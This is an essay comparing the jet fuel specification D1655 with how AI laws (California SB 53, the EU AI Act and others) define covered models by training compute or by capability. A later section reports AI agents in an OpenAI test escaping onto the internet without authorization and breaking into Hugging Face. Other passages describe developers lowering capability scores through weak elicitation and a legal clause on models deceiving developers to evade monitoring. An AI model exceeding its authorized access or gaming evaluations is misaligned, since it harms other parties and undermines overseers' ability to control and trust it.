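# Defining regulated AI by measured capability: what the jet fuel specification can and cannot teach

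## How jet fuel is specified, and what an AI counterpart would define

Every law on advanced artificial intelligence needs a rule for which AI models it covers, and lawmakers can write that rule in two ways. A composition definition names the ingredients, technique or architecture, so the law covers a model because of how its developer made it. A performance specification states how a thing must behave in named tests and leaves open how anyone makes it. Present AI laws rely mostly on composition, usually through a threshold for the computing power used in training. A performance specification for AI would identify models by what they can do in tests.

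Jet fuel has been defined roughly this way for more than sixty years. Refineries make it from different oils by different processes, and an airliner can fill up in Houston and again in Singapore because both deliveries passed much the same tests. The main American list of those tests is D1655, which the standards body ASTM International first approved in 1959. Its committee has since found that tests can settle some questions about a fuel, but fewer than the phrase "performance specification" suggests.

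### A mixture without a recipe

Kerosene jet fuel is a mixture of hydrocarbons, molecules of carbon and hydrogen, mostly with between 8 and 16 carbon atoms each. In *Aviation Fuels Technical Review*, a handbook from the oil company Chevron, Hemighaus, Boval and colleagues (2006) guessed that a typical fuel holds a thousand or more compounds. They could not give an exact count because the laboratory methods of the day could not separate them all. The proportions vary with the crude oil and the refinery, so two batches of good jet fuel can differ in composition. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Aviation Turbine Fuels* (2024) therefore calls an exact definition of the composition impossible, and says that it evolved "primarily as a performance specification rather than a compositional specification".

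That was a practical response to kerosene, which no chemist can define with a formula. JP-10, a fuel for air-launched missiles, is essentially one compound, so its formula is enough to define it.

The table gives the main limits from the 2024 edition for the two civil grades. Jet A is the usual grade in the United States and Jet A-1 in most of the rest of the world.

| Property | Limit | What goes wrong outside it |
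|---|---|---|
| Flash point | at least 38 °C | Vapor above the fuel catches fire too easily, during handling or after a crash |
| Freezing point | at most −40 °C (Jet A) or −47 °C (Jet A-1) | Wax crystals slow or stop the flow from tank to engine |
| Density at 15 °C | 775 to 840 kg/m³ | Fuel that is too light puts less energy in a full tank and shortens the range |
| Net heat of combustion | at least 42.8 MJ/kg | Each kilogram carries the aircraft less far |
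| Smoke point | at least 25 mm, or at least 18 mm with no more than 3% naphthalenes | Glowing soot overheats and cracks the combustor walls, and wears the turbine blades |
| Thermal stability | in 2.5 hours at 260 °C, a filter pressure drop of at most 25 mm of mercury and only slight deposits on a heated tube | Gum from hot fuel clogs nozzles, filters and heat exchangers |
| Aromatics | at most 25% by volume | More soot, with the same damage to the engine |
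| Sulfur | at most 0.30% by mass in total, and 0.003% as mercaptans | Mercaptans corrode the fuel system, and sulfur of any kind adds sulfur oxides to the exhaust |

ASTM revises the document often. It had reached edition 24d by December 2024, and edition 26b, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Aviation Turbine Fuels* (2026), came out in June. Much of the revision concerns measurement methods rather than limits. One proposal, ASTM's *Revision of D1655-25a Standard Specification for Aviation Turbine Fuels* (2025), would add a new way of finding the freezing point. The freezing points themselves have not changed, and *Technical Guidance on the Use of Jet A Fuel* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, IATA, repeats both figures.

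Few of these tests measure performance in flight. For the smoke point, a technician burns the fuel in a wick lamp and raises the flame until it smokes. The result is the height, in millimeters, of the tallest flame that doesn't smoke. Thermal instability damages an engine only after hundreds or thousands of hours, which is too long for a laboratory test, so technicians pump fuel over a tube much hotter than usual and check for deposits after two and a half hours. The freezing point is a proxy for whether the pumps can still move the fuel, which they usually can at temperatures 4 to 15 °C below it, according to Hemighaus and colleagues. Engineers trust these laboratory substitutes because long experience ties their readings to what happens in engines.

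To interpret a number in the table, a reader also needs its test method, the written procedure for measuring the property. The limit on aromatics is 25% by one method and 26.5% by another. Two approved flash point testers can disagree by as much as 1.5 °C on the same fuel, so ASTM names a referee method to settle disputes. Hemighaus and colleagues report that the standards bodies adopt no new requirement until a standard method exists for measuring it. A legislature that followed this practice would leave an ability, however worrying, out of its definition of regulated AI until someone had written a usable test for it.

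The limits also depend on where the fuel will be used. The US Navy uses a kerosene with a flash point of at least 60 °C because a fire on an aircraft carrier is so dangerous. Jet A-1 has a lower freezing point than Jet A for long polar flights, while American airlines accept Jet A partly because refineries can get a few percent more of it from the same oil. In the spring of 2026, disruption in the Persian Gulf tightened Europe's supply of Jet A-1, and suppliers looked at bringing in Jet A. EASA's *Aviation Turbine Fuel* (2026), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, raised no objection to Jet A itself but warned that a delivery ticket wrongly marked "Jet A-1" could lead a crew to fly outside the aircraft's safe limits. Both grades pass their tests under D1655, but safety depends on matching the fuel to the aircraft. Regulators set that match separately, in the certificate for each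 aircraft type.

### Where passing the tests was not enough

ASTM has never relied on the tests alone. It calls D1655 a performance specification, but acknowledges in the same paragraph that this approach rests on accumulated experience, and so restricts what the fuel may be made from. Jet fuel must consist mainly of refined hydrocarbons from crude oil, natural gas liquids, heavy oil, shale oil or oil sands. Anything else needs specific approval.

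ASTM permits only the additives on its list, several of them identified by brand, and specifies a dose for each, such as no more than 24 milligrams of antioxidant per liter. It also limits contaminants, including traces of biodiesel from shared pipelines, which may not exceed 50 milligrams per kilogram. The main table opens with a group of limits under the heading "Composition", which covers aromatics and sulfur. D1655 therefore centers on performance tests but also regulates composition.

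The reason for this restriction became clear with synthetic fuel. The Fischer-Tropsch process builds hydrocarbons from carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which producers can make from coal, natural gas or biomass. The resulting fuel burns more cleanly than petroleum kerosene because it contains almost no sulfur or nitrogen and no aromatics, the ring-shaped molecules that cause much of the soot. It is excellent fuel when judged by the upper limits for aromatics and sulfur.

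Fuel without aromatics might also leak out of aircraft. Some of the rubber-like seals in a fuel system swell when they absorb aromatics, which helps them to seal. Hemighaus, Boval and colleagues (2006), in *Alternative Jet Fuels*, described the industry's concern that a switch to aromatic-free fuel would shrink those seals. D1655 set a maximum for aromatics but no minimum. Nobody had needed one, because petroleum kerosene always contained some. The pure synthetic product would have failed the density limit because it is too light, but that is more luck than design, since the limit has nothing to do with seals.

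The remedy was to blend synthetic fuel with conventional fuel and keep at least 8% aromatics in the mixture. Hemighaus and colleagues acknowledged that the figure came mainly from experience and could move up or down. ASTM later wrote an 8% minimum into D7566, its separate specification for fuels with synthetic components. The minimum is a composition rule that only approximates a performance test. The FAA's *Impact of Alternative Jet Fuel and Fuel Blends*, a study for the US aviation regulator, found that swelling depends on the fuel's whole composition. Lighter molecules and molecules that form hydrogen bonds swell seals more, so two fuels with 8% aromatics can affect the same seal differently.

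ASTM concluded in an annex to D1655 that the tests in the main table are batch-to-batch quality checs that assume a fuel much like those of the past. Passing all of them gives no basis for assuming that a fuel with a novel composition will work in existing aircraft. Approval therefore goes by production process. The first approval of a synthetic fuel covered one product from one location, made by the South African company Sasol. D7566 made the procedure more general, with an annex for each type of synthetic component; there were eight by early 2025. According to EASA's *Risks Related to Out of Specification Aviation Turbine Fuels* (2025), a producer first shows that the component meets the annex for its type. The component is then blended with conventional fuel, and the finished blend has to pass a further table of tests. After that it counts as ordinary D1655 fuel and can share the same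 pipes and tanks.

To get a new annex, a producer goes through the four-tier evaluation in another ASTM document, D4054. The first tier consists of the ordinary specification tests. The second covers "fit-for-purpose" properties, including the effect on seals and other materials, which matter for safety but aren't covered by routine tests. The third consists of trials on components and test rigs, and the fourth is runs in a full engine, if the engine and aircraft makers still want more evidence. Only the first tier resembles the testing of a normal batch. The later, more expensive tiers check whether passing the routine tests is still good evidence that the new fuel is suitable for use.

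The output of an approved process can change after approval. In *Increased Risk of Out-of-Specification Fuels*, EASA fuel expert Rauch described a component made from fats and oils that met its specification but had an unusual boiling pattern. Half of it had evaporated at a temperature outside the range of the samples used for the original approval. Rauch was concerned because the safety properties that routine tests don't cover had been shown to hold only within that range.

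AI tests will have the same weakness as the jet fuel specification. The people who design a test of, say, skill at breaking into computer networks have certain models in mind, with typical strengths and failures, and they learn what a score means by watching those models. A model built differently may score low and still be dangerous, much as clean synthetic kerosene could meet the sulfur limit and still shrink a seal.

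### Certificates from refinery to wing

D1655 applies to batches, which are discrete quantities of fuel. The refinery tests a representative sample of each batch; averaged readings from the flowing product do not count. The laboratory then issues a Certificate of Quality, which lists a result for every property in the main table, the method used for each result and the additives in the batch. Later in the supply chain, independent inspectors issue Certificates of Analysis. These report the main properties again but may lack details that only the manufacturer has to record, so ASTM does not treat the two certificates as equivalent.

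A certificate describes the fuel on the day of the test, but fuel changes on its way to the aircraft. It picks up water, rust and traces of other products carried in the same pipe. It leaves the refinery sterile but soon has microbes living in it wherever it touches water. In May, JIG, a group that sets standards for handling aviation fuel, warned in its *Joint Notice to Industry* (2026) of a recent rise in reports of such contamination at airports. Hemighaus and colleagues explain that two stable fuels can also become less stable when mixed, because each may contain only some of the ingredients of a harmful reaction.

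So the industry tests the fuel again between the refinery and the fuel truck, under standards other than D1655. Under IATA's guidance, fuel may need certification or recertification at refineries, import terminals, depots, intermediate storage and any other point where custody passes from one party to another. A site that blends synthetic fuel counts as the origin of a new batch and has to certify it afresh, with documents that trace every component back to its maker.

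A fuel's paperwork can be wrong. Rauch's presentation included a component that failed its specification although it was documented as having passed. EU law has required a minimum share of sustainable fuel at airports since 2025. The minimum started at 2% and is due to reach 70% by 2050. Synthetic components cost far more than fossil fuel, and EASA warned that the price may attract fraud. It recommended audits of suppliers, particularly new ones, and certification by independent laboratories.

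Testing would be easier for AI in one respect. Copies of a model are identical, unlike barrels of kerosene, so a regulator who tests one copy has tested them all. But it would also be harder, because developers and users deliberately alter models after the test, while fuel suppliers mostly try to keep their product from changing.

### What the AI definition would be about

An AI model is a large neural network, which consists of a fixed arithmetic procedure and a very long list of numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. A system is the model together with everything around it, such as standing instructions, filters, and access to a web browser or code editor. It often includes a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools or memory, or lets it work through a task in steps. The same model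 can be used in thousands of systems and can do more in some than in others. Model and system are comparable to fuel and aircraft, except that nobody certifies the AI system.

Developers make a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after each round of errors. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens the behavior that scored well.

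Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in all of this. For pretraining there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six counts the operations per parameter for each training token. The network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 1.02 × 10^26, just above the 10^26 that appears in some American laws.

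The estimate should count only the parameters each token passes through, which in many current models are a fraction of the total. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the answer would fall to about 10^25. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, where much of the compute goes into generating attempts rather than reading text, so a developer has to add that separately. Even a careful estimate measures what went into the model, so it is a composition figure, closer to a refinery's fuel bill than to a test of the finished fuel such as flash point.

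Capability, the other kind of quantity, is what a model can do at a stated level under a stated test method. The method has to fix the tools, the time allowed and the scoring, just as the thermal stability test fixes 260 °C and two and a half hours. Unlike a test of kerosene's flash point, it also has to specify how much effort testers must put into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability. Models often show that ability only after skilled prompting, with the right tools or after some further training.

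A law's trigger is the condition that brings a model or its developer under the law's duties, and a covered model is one that meets that condition. A trigger can rest on training compute, on a capability threshold (a stated level of ability at which duties begin), or on both.

### Letting a product in, or catching a hazard

D1655 identifies fuels that may be used in aircraft, whereas an AI trigger would identify hazardous models and impose duties only on those. The same measurement can serve either purpose. Flash point is one of the properties that determine whether a fuel meets D1655, but the National Fire Protection Association and the US Department of Transportation also use it to define which liquids count as flammable or combustible. In those definitions it works as a trigger, because a low flash point subjects a liquid to the rules for dangerous goods.

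The reversal changes how the tests combine. A fuel has to pass every test, but a model is covered if it crosses any one threshold, so great skill in biology would be enough even if the model were very bad at hacking. The reversal also changes motives. A refiner wants a good result and has every reason to run the test properly, whereas a developer close to a threshold is better off with a low score. The developer can get one without lying, by testing the model without good tools or stopping the elicitation early.

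The biggest difference is in how the two systems treat what nobody foresaw. A fuel of unfamiliar origin is excluded until its maker has paid for the D4054 evaluation and won approval, so gaps in the routine tests do limited harm. Under a pure capability trigger, a model with an unfamiliar and dangerous ability triggers no duties until someone thinks to test for that ability, a job that falls to the regulator. The fuel industry covered its gap with a rule about ingredients. An AI law could do something similar by adding a second condition, based on training compute or method, to send unusual models for closer examination before anyone relied on their scores.

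## What present AI laws use as their trigger, and what they miss

American states have so far enacted only the compute condition. California, New York and Illinois each regulate "frontier models", roughly the most advanced general-purpose ones, and identify them by the number of operations used in training. The European Union has a capability definition in force but prescribes no test for the capability, so it also relies mainly on an operation count. Hardly any legislature has tried to name architectures, the closest equivalent to a recipe, and the one serious attempt at a list of techniques failed before it became law.

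### The list of techniques that Europe dropped

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that defined an "AI system" as software that was developed with a technique listed in Annex I and produced outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people had set. The annex covered machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have written; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimization methods.

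Read literally, that last entry covered a lot of ordinary software. For example, a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to sales figures uses a statistical approach to produce a prediction. The list of techniques could also become outdated, so the proposal gave the Commission the power to update it.

EU governments deleted the annex in their joint position of December 2022. To separate AI from simpler software, they kept only machine learning and logic-based approaches, and named these in the definition itself. The European Parliament preferred wording close to that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the final Act of 2024 names no technique. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. This definition covers both spam filters and frontier models, so the EU needed a separate trigger for duties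 on the most capable models.

### Counting operations in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, set the pattern for American AI laws. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out that this count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by moving work from one stage to another.

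Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which meets the compute test and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Developers that meet only the compute test have lighter duties. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, any frontier developer must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and the bill protects employees who report certain risks. Legislators raised the revenue threshold to address objections to the bill, according to the same analysis.

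New York's RAISE Act originally set a similar compute threshold but also required the training to have cost at least $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* recounts that amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost and distillation provisions with California's language. The change made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but it removed the only clause in these laws aimed at cheap copies of expensive models.

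| Text | Status | Compute line | What else matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | 10^26 | Most duties need revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law | 10^26 | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | 10^26 | As in California |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in the US House | 10^26 | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Law | 10^25, as a presumption | The model's capabilities, compared with the most advanced models |

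Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also drafted a federal bill. The draft, which leaked in October 2026, sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations.

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The administration set it somewhat above any model then on the market, so that the rules would apply to the next generation. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for the number, and nobody had shown that something dangerous happens at 10^26 operations but not at half as many. The flash point limit in D1655 is also a round number, but it is based on decades of experience handling kerosene.

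These laws also apply only to the model and its developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties on developers alone. A company that takes a model below the threshold and builds a scaffold around it, with good tools and many attempts at each task, may end up with a system more capable than some frontier models. The trigger doesn't cover that company because it didn't train the model.

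### Europe's capability definition

The EU AI Act uses capability as its trigger for regulating "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Evaluators are to judge this with appropriate technical tools and methods, including indicators and benchmarks, so the Act has the outline of a performance specification.

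The EU AI Act doesn't specify how to test for high-impact capabilities. It doesn't say which benchmarks count, what score matches the most advanced models, or how much effort testers must put into drawing out a model's capabilities. The fuel standards bodies would have waited for a test method, but the EU went ahead without one. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Because any developer can calculate training compute, it decides most cases in practice.

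The European count is also wider than the Californian one. The Act's recitals, which explain the articles, count the computation for all activities meant to improve a model before its release, explicitly including synthetic data generation. The total therefore includes some of the computation used in distillation. The recitals don't mention the computation used to train the stronger model that produced the data, although this is usually far larger.

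A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission, and can try to rebut the presumption in that notification by arguing that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The Center for Data Innovation describes this as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can reject the argument. This addresses one worry about developers' motives under a capability trigger. A developer still gains from a low score, but its model stays covered until it persuades a regulator that the score is real.

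The Commission can also reach below 10^25. It may designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the presumed group. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that decision, and most of them have little to do with tested ability:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
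- the training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the annex presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
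- the number of registered end-users

Only the fifth criterion concerns capability. The first three concern composition, and the last two concern how many people a failure would affect. Regulators can reasonably consider reach, but gaining business subscribers doesn't make a model better at designing a pathogen.

Article 3(64) also sets no fixed level. A flash point limit of 38 °C stays the same, whereas the European definition is like calling a liquid flammable if it catches fire as easily as the most flammable liquid on the market. The threshold rises when developers release stronger models. A model that matched the best of 2024 then falls below it, although it can help an attacker just as much as before. A moving threshold makes sense if the main fear is of new abilities that nobody has yet seen, since those will probably appear first in the strongest models, but it makes much less sense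 for a known hazard, where what matters is whether the model can do the harmful thing at all.

The presumption also matches the definition less well over time. Many models now exceed 10^25 operations while only a few match the most advanced, so by the Act's own wording the presumption should be wrong for a growing share of the models it catches. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, as algorithms and hardware improve. The benchmarks matter more, because with them Article 3(64) could be applied to a model directly.

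The Act also measures something broader than the risks it is meant to address. High-impact capability is a single, general quality that an average over many benchmarks might express, while the EU's code of practice for these models concentrates on four specific dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model could be mediocre overall but highly capable in one of these areas.

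### Capable models under the line

For three years the debate about the 10^26-operation threshold was partly guesswork, because developers kept their training compute secret. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed some of the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article mainly about limits on pretraining loss. He reported that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that many used considerably less.

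Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, made the same disclosure on social media that day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news story, he wrote that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. The figures reportedly include post-training, so they are comparable with California's count.

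SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. By these numbers, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were not frontier models under California law, so the requirement did not apply to them. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but a less forthcoming company with equally efficient training could have released similar models without publishing a report.

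The word "most" allows for exceptions, which may well include the largest models. The day after the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, called it bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public clues, replied that Kaplan's and McCandlish's wording is consistent with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, the company's strongest models, having used more than 10^26 operations. He thought the same was probably true of Claude Opus 5.5. If these models did exceed that figure, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a safety framework, and the law covers its strongest models but not most of its others.

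Nesov's own earlier estimate shows how hard it is to place a model from outside. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. The revised guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens each. The standard formula gives:

- before: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26
- after: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

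The first figure is three times the legal threshold, and the second is below it. The difference came from two quantities that nobody outside the company could see. A regulator with access to the developer's records could settle the matter in an afternoon, but one that used public estimates to decide whose records to request would have started with the wrong list of developers.

The published counts of models above each threshold need the same caution. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass 10^26, in February 2025. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Epoch projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that only a few models exceeded 10^26 and that the other major developers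 would probably pass it soon. However, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 stayed below that threshold.

The Center for Data Innovation worries mainly that a compute threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. Anthropic's disclosure points to the opposite failure, in which the threshold misses capable models. Both can happen at once, since a fixed threshold covers large, inefficient models of middling ability and misses efficient, strong ones. Raising or lowering it reduces one error but increases the other.

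### When the incident falls outside the law

Some failures of these laws have causes other than the compute threshold. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test got onto the internet without authorization and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

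SB 53's reporting rule depends on the event as well as on the model. Losing control of a frontier model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe and is not behavior that an evaluation was designed to bring out. A break-in that harms only another company's computers can fall outside these rules, however much compute was used to train the model.

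State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 used the same 10^26 compute threshold as SB 53 and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. If Wiener is right, the compute threshold is probably not why SB 53 failed to cover the incident.

California has since moved toward broader coverage. In November, a report from its Government Operations Agency recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators adopt the baseline, the trigger will matter less for basic duties. The cap would need its own definition, and it is hard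 to see how that could be based on a count of computing operations.

### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Efficiency gains can be put in numbers. If developers get better at training by a factor g each year, then the compute needed for a given level of ability after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated g at about six. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024), found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. The table starts with a model that needed exactly 10^26 operations when a legislature set its threshold at that number.

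| Years later | Compute for the same ability, at sixfold a year | Compute if it halves every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in a little over 15 months (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years). Lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore offset about 15 months of decline, or a little over two years at the slower rate. SB 53 requires an annual reassessment of its definitions. Between reviews, at the faster rate, the compute needed to match a model exactly at the threshold would fall to a sixth of what it was.

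These averages probably overstate the gains for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs and that progress for small models has been far slower than people had assumed. A university group can't count on a sixfold reduction in compute every year. The firms best placed to use the new methods are already training near the legal threshold, and Anthropic's disclosure concerns one of them. Nesov's figures suggest a similar but smaller effect. If the first version of Fable needed 3 × 10^26 operations, a threefold improvement in methods during 2026 would let Anthropic build an equally capable model with 10^26, right at the law's threshold.

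Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year. A legislature therefore has to keep raising its compute threshold if it wants to cover only the leading few models, but has to keep lowering it if it wants to cover a fixed level of ability, because training is becoming more efficient. The Center for Data Innovation argues that the category should stay small, and proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on relevant capabilities and update it regularly. That would help with the efficiency problem but wouldn't settle whether a dangerous ability should stop counting once hundreds of models have it.

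### The case for compute, and the case against

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, is the best-known defense of compute thresholds. It argues that compute is easy to count, and that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when no one can yet test the model. Outsiders can check the developer's figure against records of chips and cloud services. The paper adds that compute tracks ability closely enough to be useful, and that a developer who uses less of it to avoid the threshold will normally get a worse model. Because large training runs are so expensive, the threshold exempts nearly all other developers.

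Heim and Koessler proposed compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of those models, rather than compute, would then determine what safeguards they need. American legislators adopted the filter but mostly left out the evaluations. Under SB 53, test results have no effect on whether a model is covered.

The events of 2026 have weakened some of this defense. Training compute can still be known in advance and counted, and no capability test can match it on either point. Compute also still tracks ability when one developer trains two models by the same method and gives one of them ten times the compute. The link is much looser between developers or from one year to the next, and a law has to compare models across both.

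Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, had made that criticism in 2024. She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and gave examples of small recent models that outperform large older ones. Falcon 180B, which an institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released the following year, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 operations. It performed better than Falcon 180B with roughly a fifth of the compute. Neither model is near a legal threshold, but a newer model can outperform an older one that used more compute at any scale.

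Hooker also stressed how much ability a developer can add with little or no training compute, through better data, access to tools or more computation at the time of use. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned legislators about the last of these. Legislators wrote most frontier laws on the assumption that developers would advance by pretraining ever larger models, just as the companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Reasoning uses computation each time a user asks a question, and a count of training operations leaves this out. Two customers can get results of very different quality from the same model if one uses a thousand times the computation per answer, but the model's legal status is the same in both cases.

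Developers also have cheaper ways to stay under a compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation lists distillation alongside quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them. Each produces a smaller model that keeps much of the original's behavior at a fraction of the cost. Measured by compute, the copy counts as a small model regardless of what it can do.

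IT之家 reports that Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, while urging governments to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. When a leading company asks for stricter rules, people may suspect that it wants to burden its rivals. McCandlish answered that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. That is plausible, but nobody can check it while the other companies keep their numbers private.

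### Regulating the developer instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed avoiding the argument about numbers by regulating companies rather than models. The trigger could be, for example, how much a company spends on AI research and development each year. Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. Ball was at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and has since joined OpenAI, according to Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*.

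Proponents of a spending trigger based their case partly on the weakness of compute thresholds. A company's spending stays high whether it invests in pretraining, reinforcement learning or better data, so a spending trigger would still work after a change of method that made a compute threshold obsolete. They also argued that many of the risks belong to the company as a whole. Poor security can expose all its models, and a developer may use an unreleased model internally for months, where it could do harm without ever becoming a product. Rules about a company's conduct can address these risks more naturally than rules that apply to each model separately.

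Going by Anthropic's figures, a trigger based on research spending would have worked well in 2026, because it would have covered the company and all its Claude models, whether they were trained with more or less than 10^26 operations.

A company-based trigger can miss a small developer that has a dangerous model, a combination that distillation makes more likely. California's legislators knew this when they added their revenue test. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation might then be necessary. A size test can also cover too much, since a rich company may spend heavily on AI that recommends films. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations shaped SB 53, had reservations about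 generic thresholds based on developer size for similar reasons. Among measures of cost, it preferred compute, ideally combined with other measures.

Fuel regulation combines the two approaches by requiring approval of the process that makes a synthetic fuel and tests of each batch. A law on large developers would resemble the process approval. It would identify which developers a regulator should oversee, but not which of their models need the strictest safeguards.

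A measure proposed for the California ballot combined scale and capability in one definition. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists tests of scale that include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million in yearly spending on AI research and development, and training above 10^26 operations. It also sets a "Frontier Capability Requirement" for the systems that the company controls. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state on the cost of such proposals, described the same combination in January, with a new state commission to define the capability threshold. Voters would be approving a capability trigger in principle, leaving the commission to decide what to test.

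## What happened when other fields regulated by measured performance

Governments have already regulated computer chips, houses and car exhaust by measured performance, and a commission that has to define a dangerous level of AI capability can learn from their experience. In each field, companies exploited the difference between what officials measured and what the officials cared about.

### Rules on design, results and management

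Suppose a regulator wants to keep plants beside a railroad from catching fire or hiding signals. It can prescribe a method, such as spraying a certain herbicide every spring. It can require a result, such as clear ground along the track, and let the railroad decide how to achieve it. Or it can make the railroad write and follow a plan for finding and removing dangerous growth. Scholars call these approaches design standards, performance standards and management-based regulation.

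*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) reports on a workshop where officials from a dozen government agencies compared their experience. It describes a loose and a tight performance standard for vegetation along railroad tracks. The loose standard forbids vegetation that is a fire hazard or blocks the view, while the tight one keeps vegetation at least three feet from the track. An inspector can check the tight standard with a tape measure, but a dry bush four feet away meets it and may still burn. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is a loose standard, and it still lacks a measurable test like the three-foot rule.

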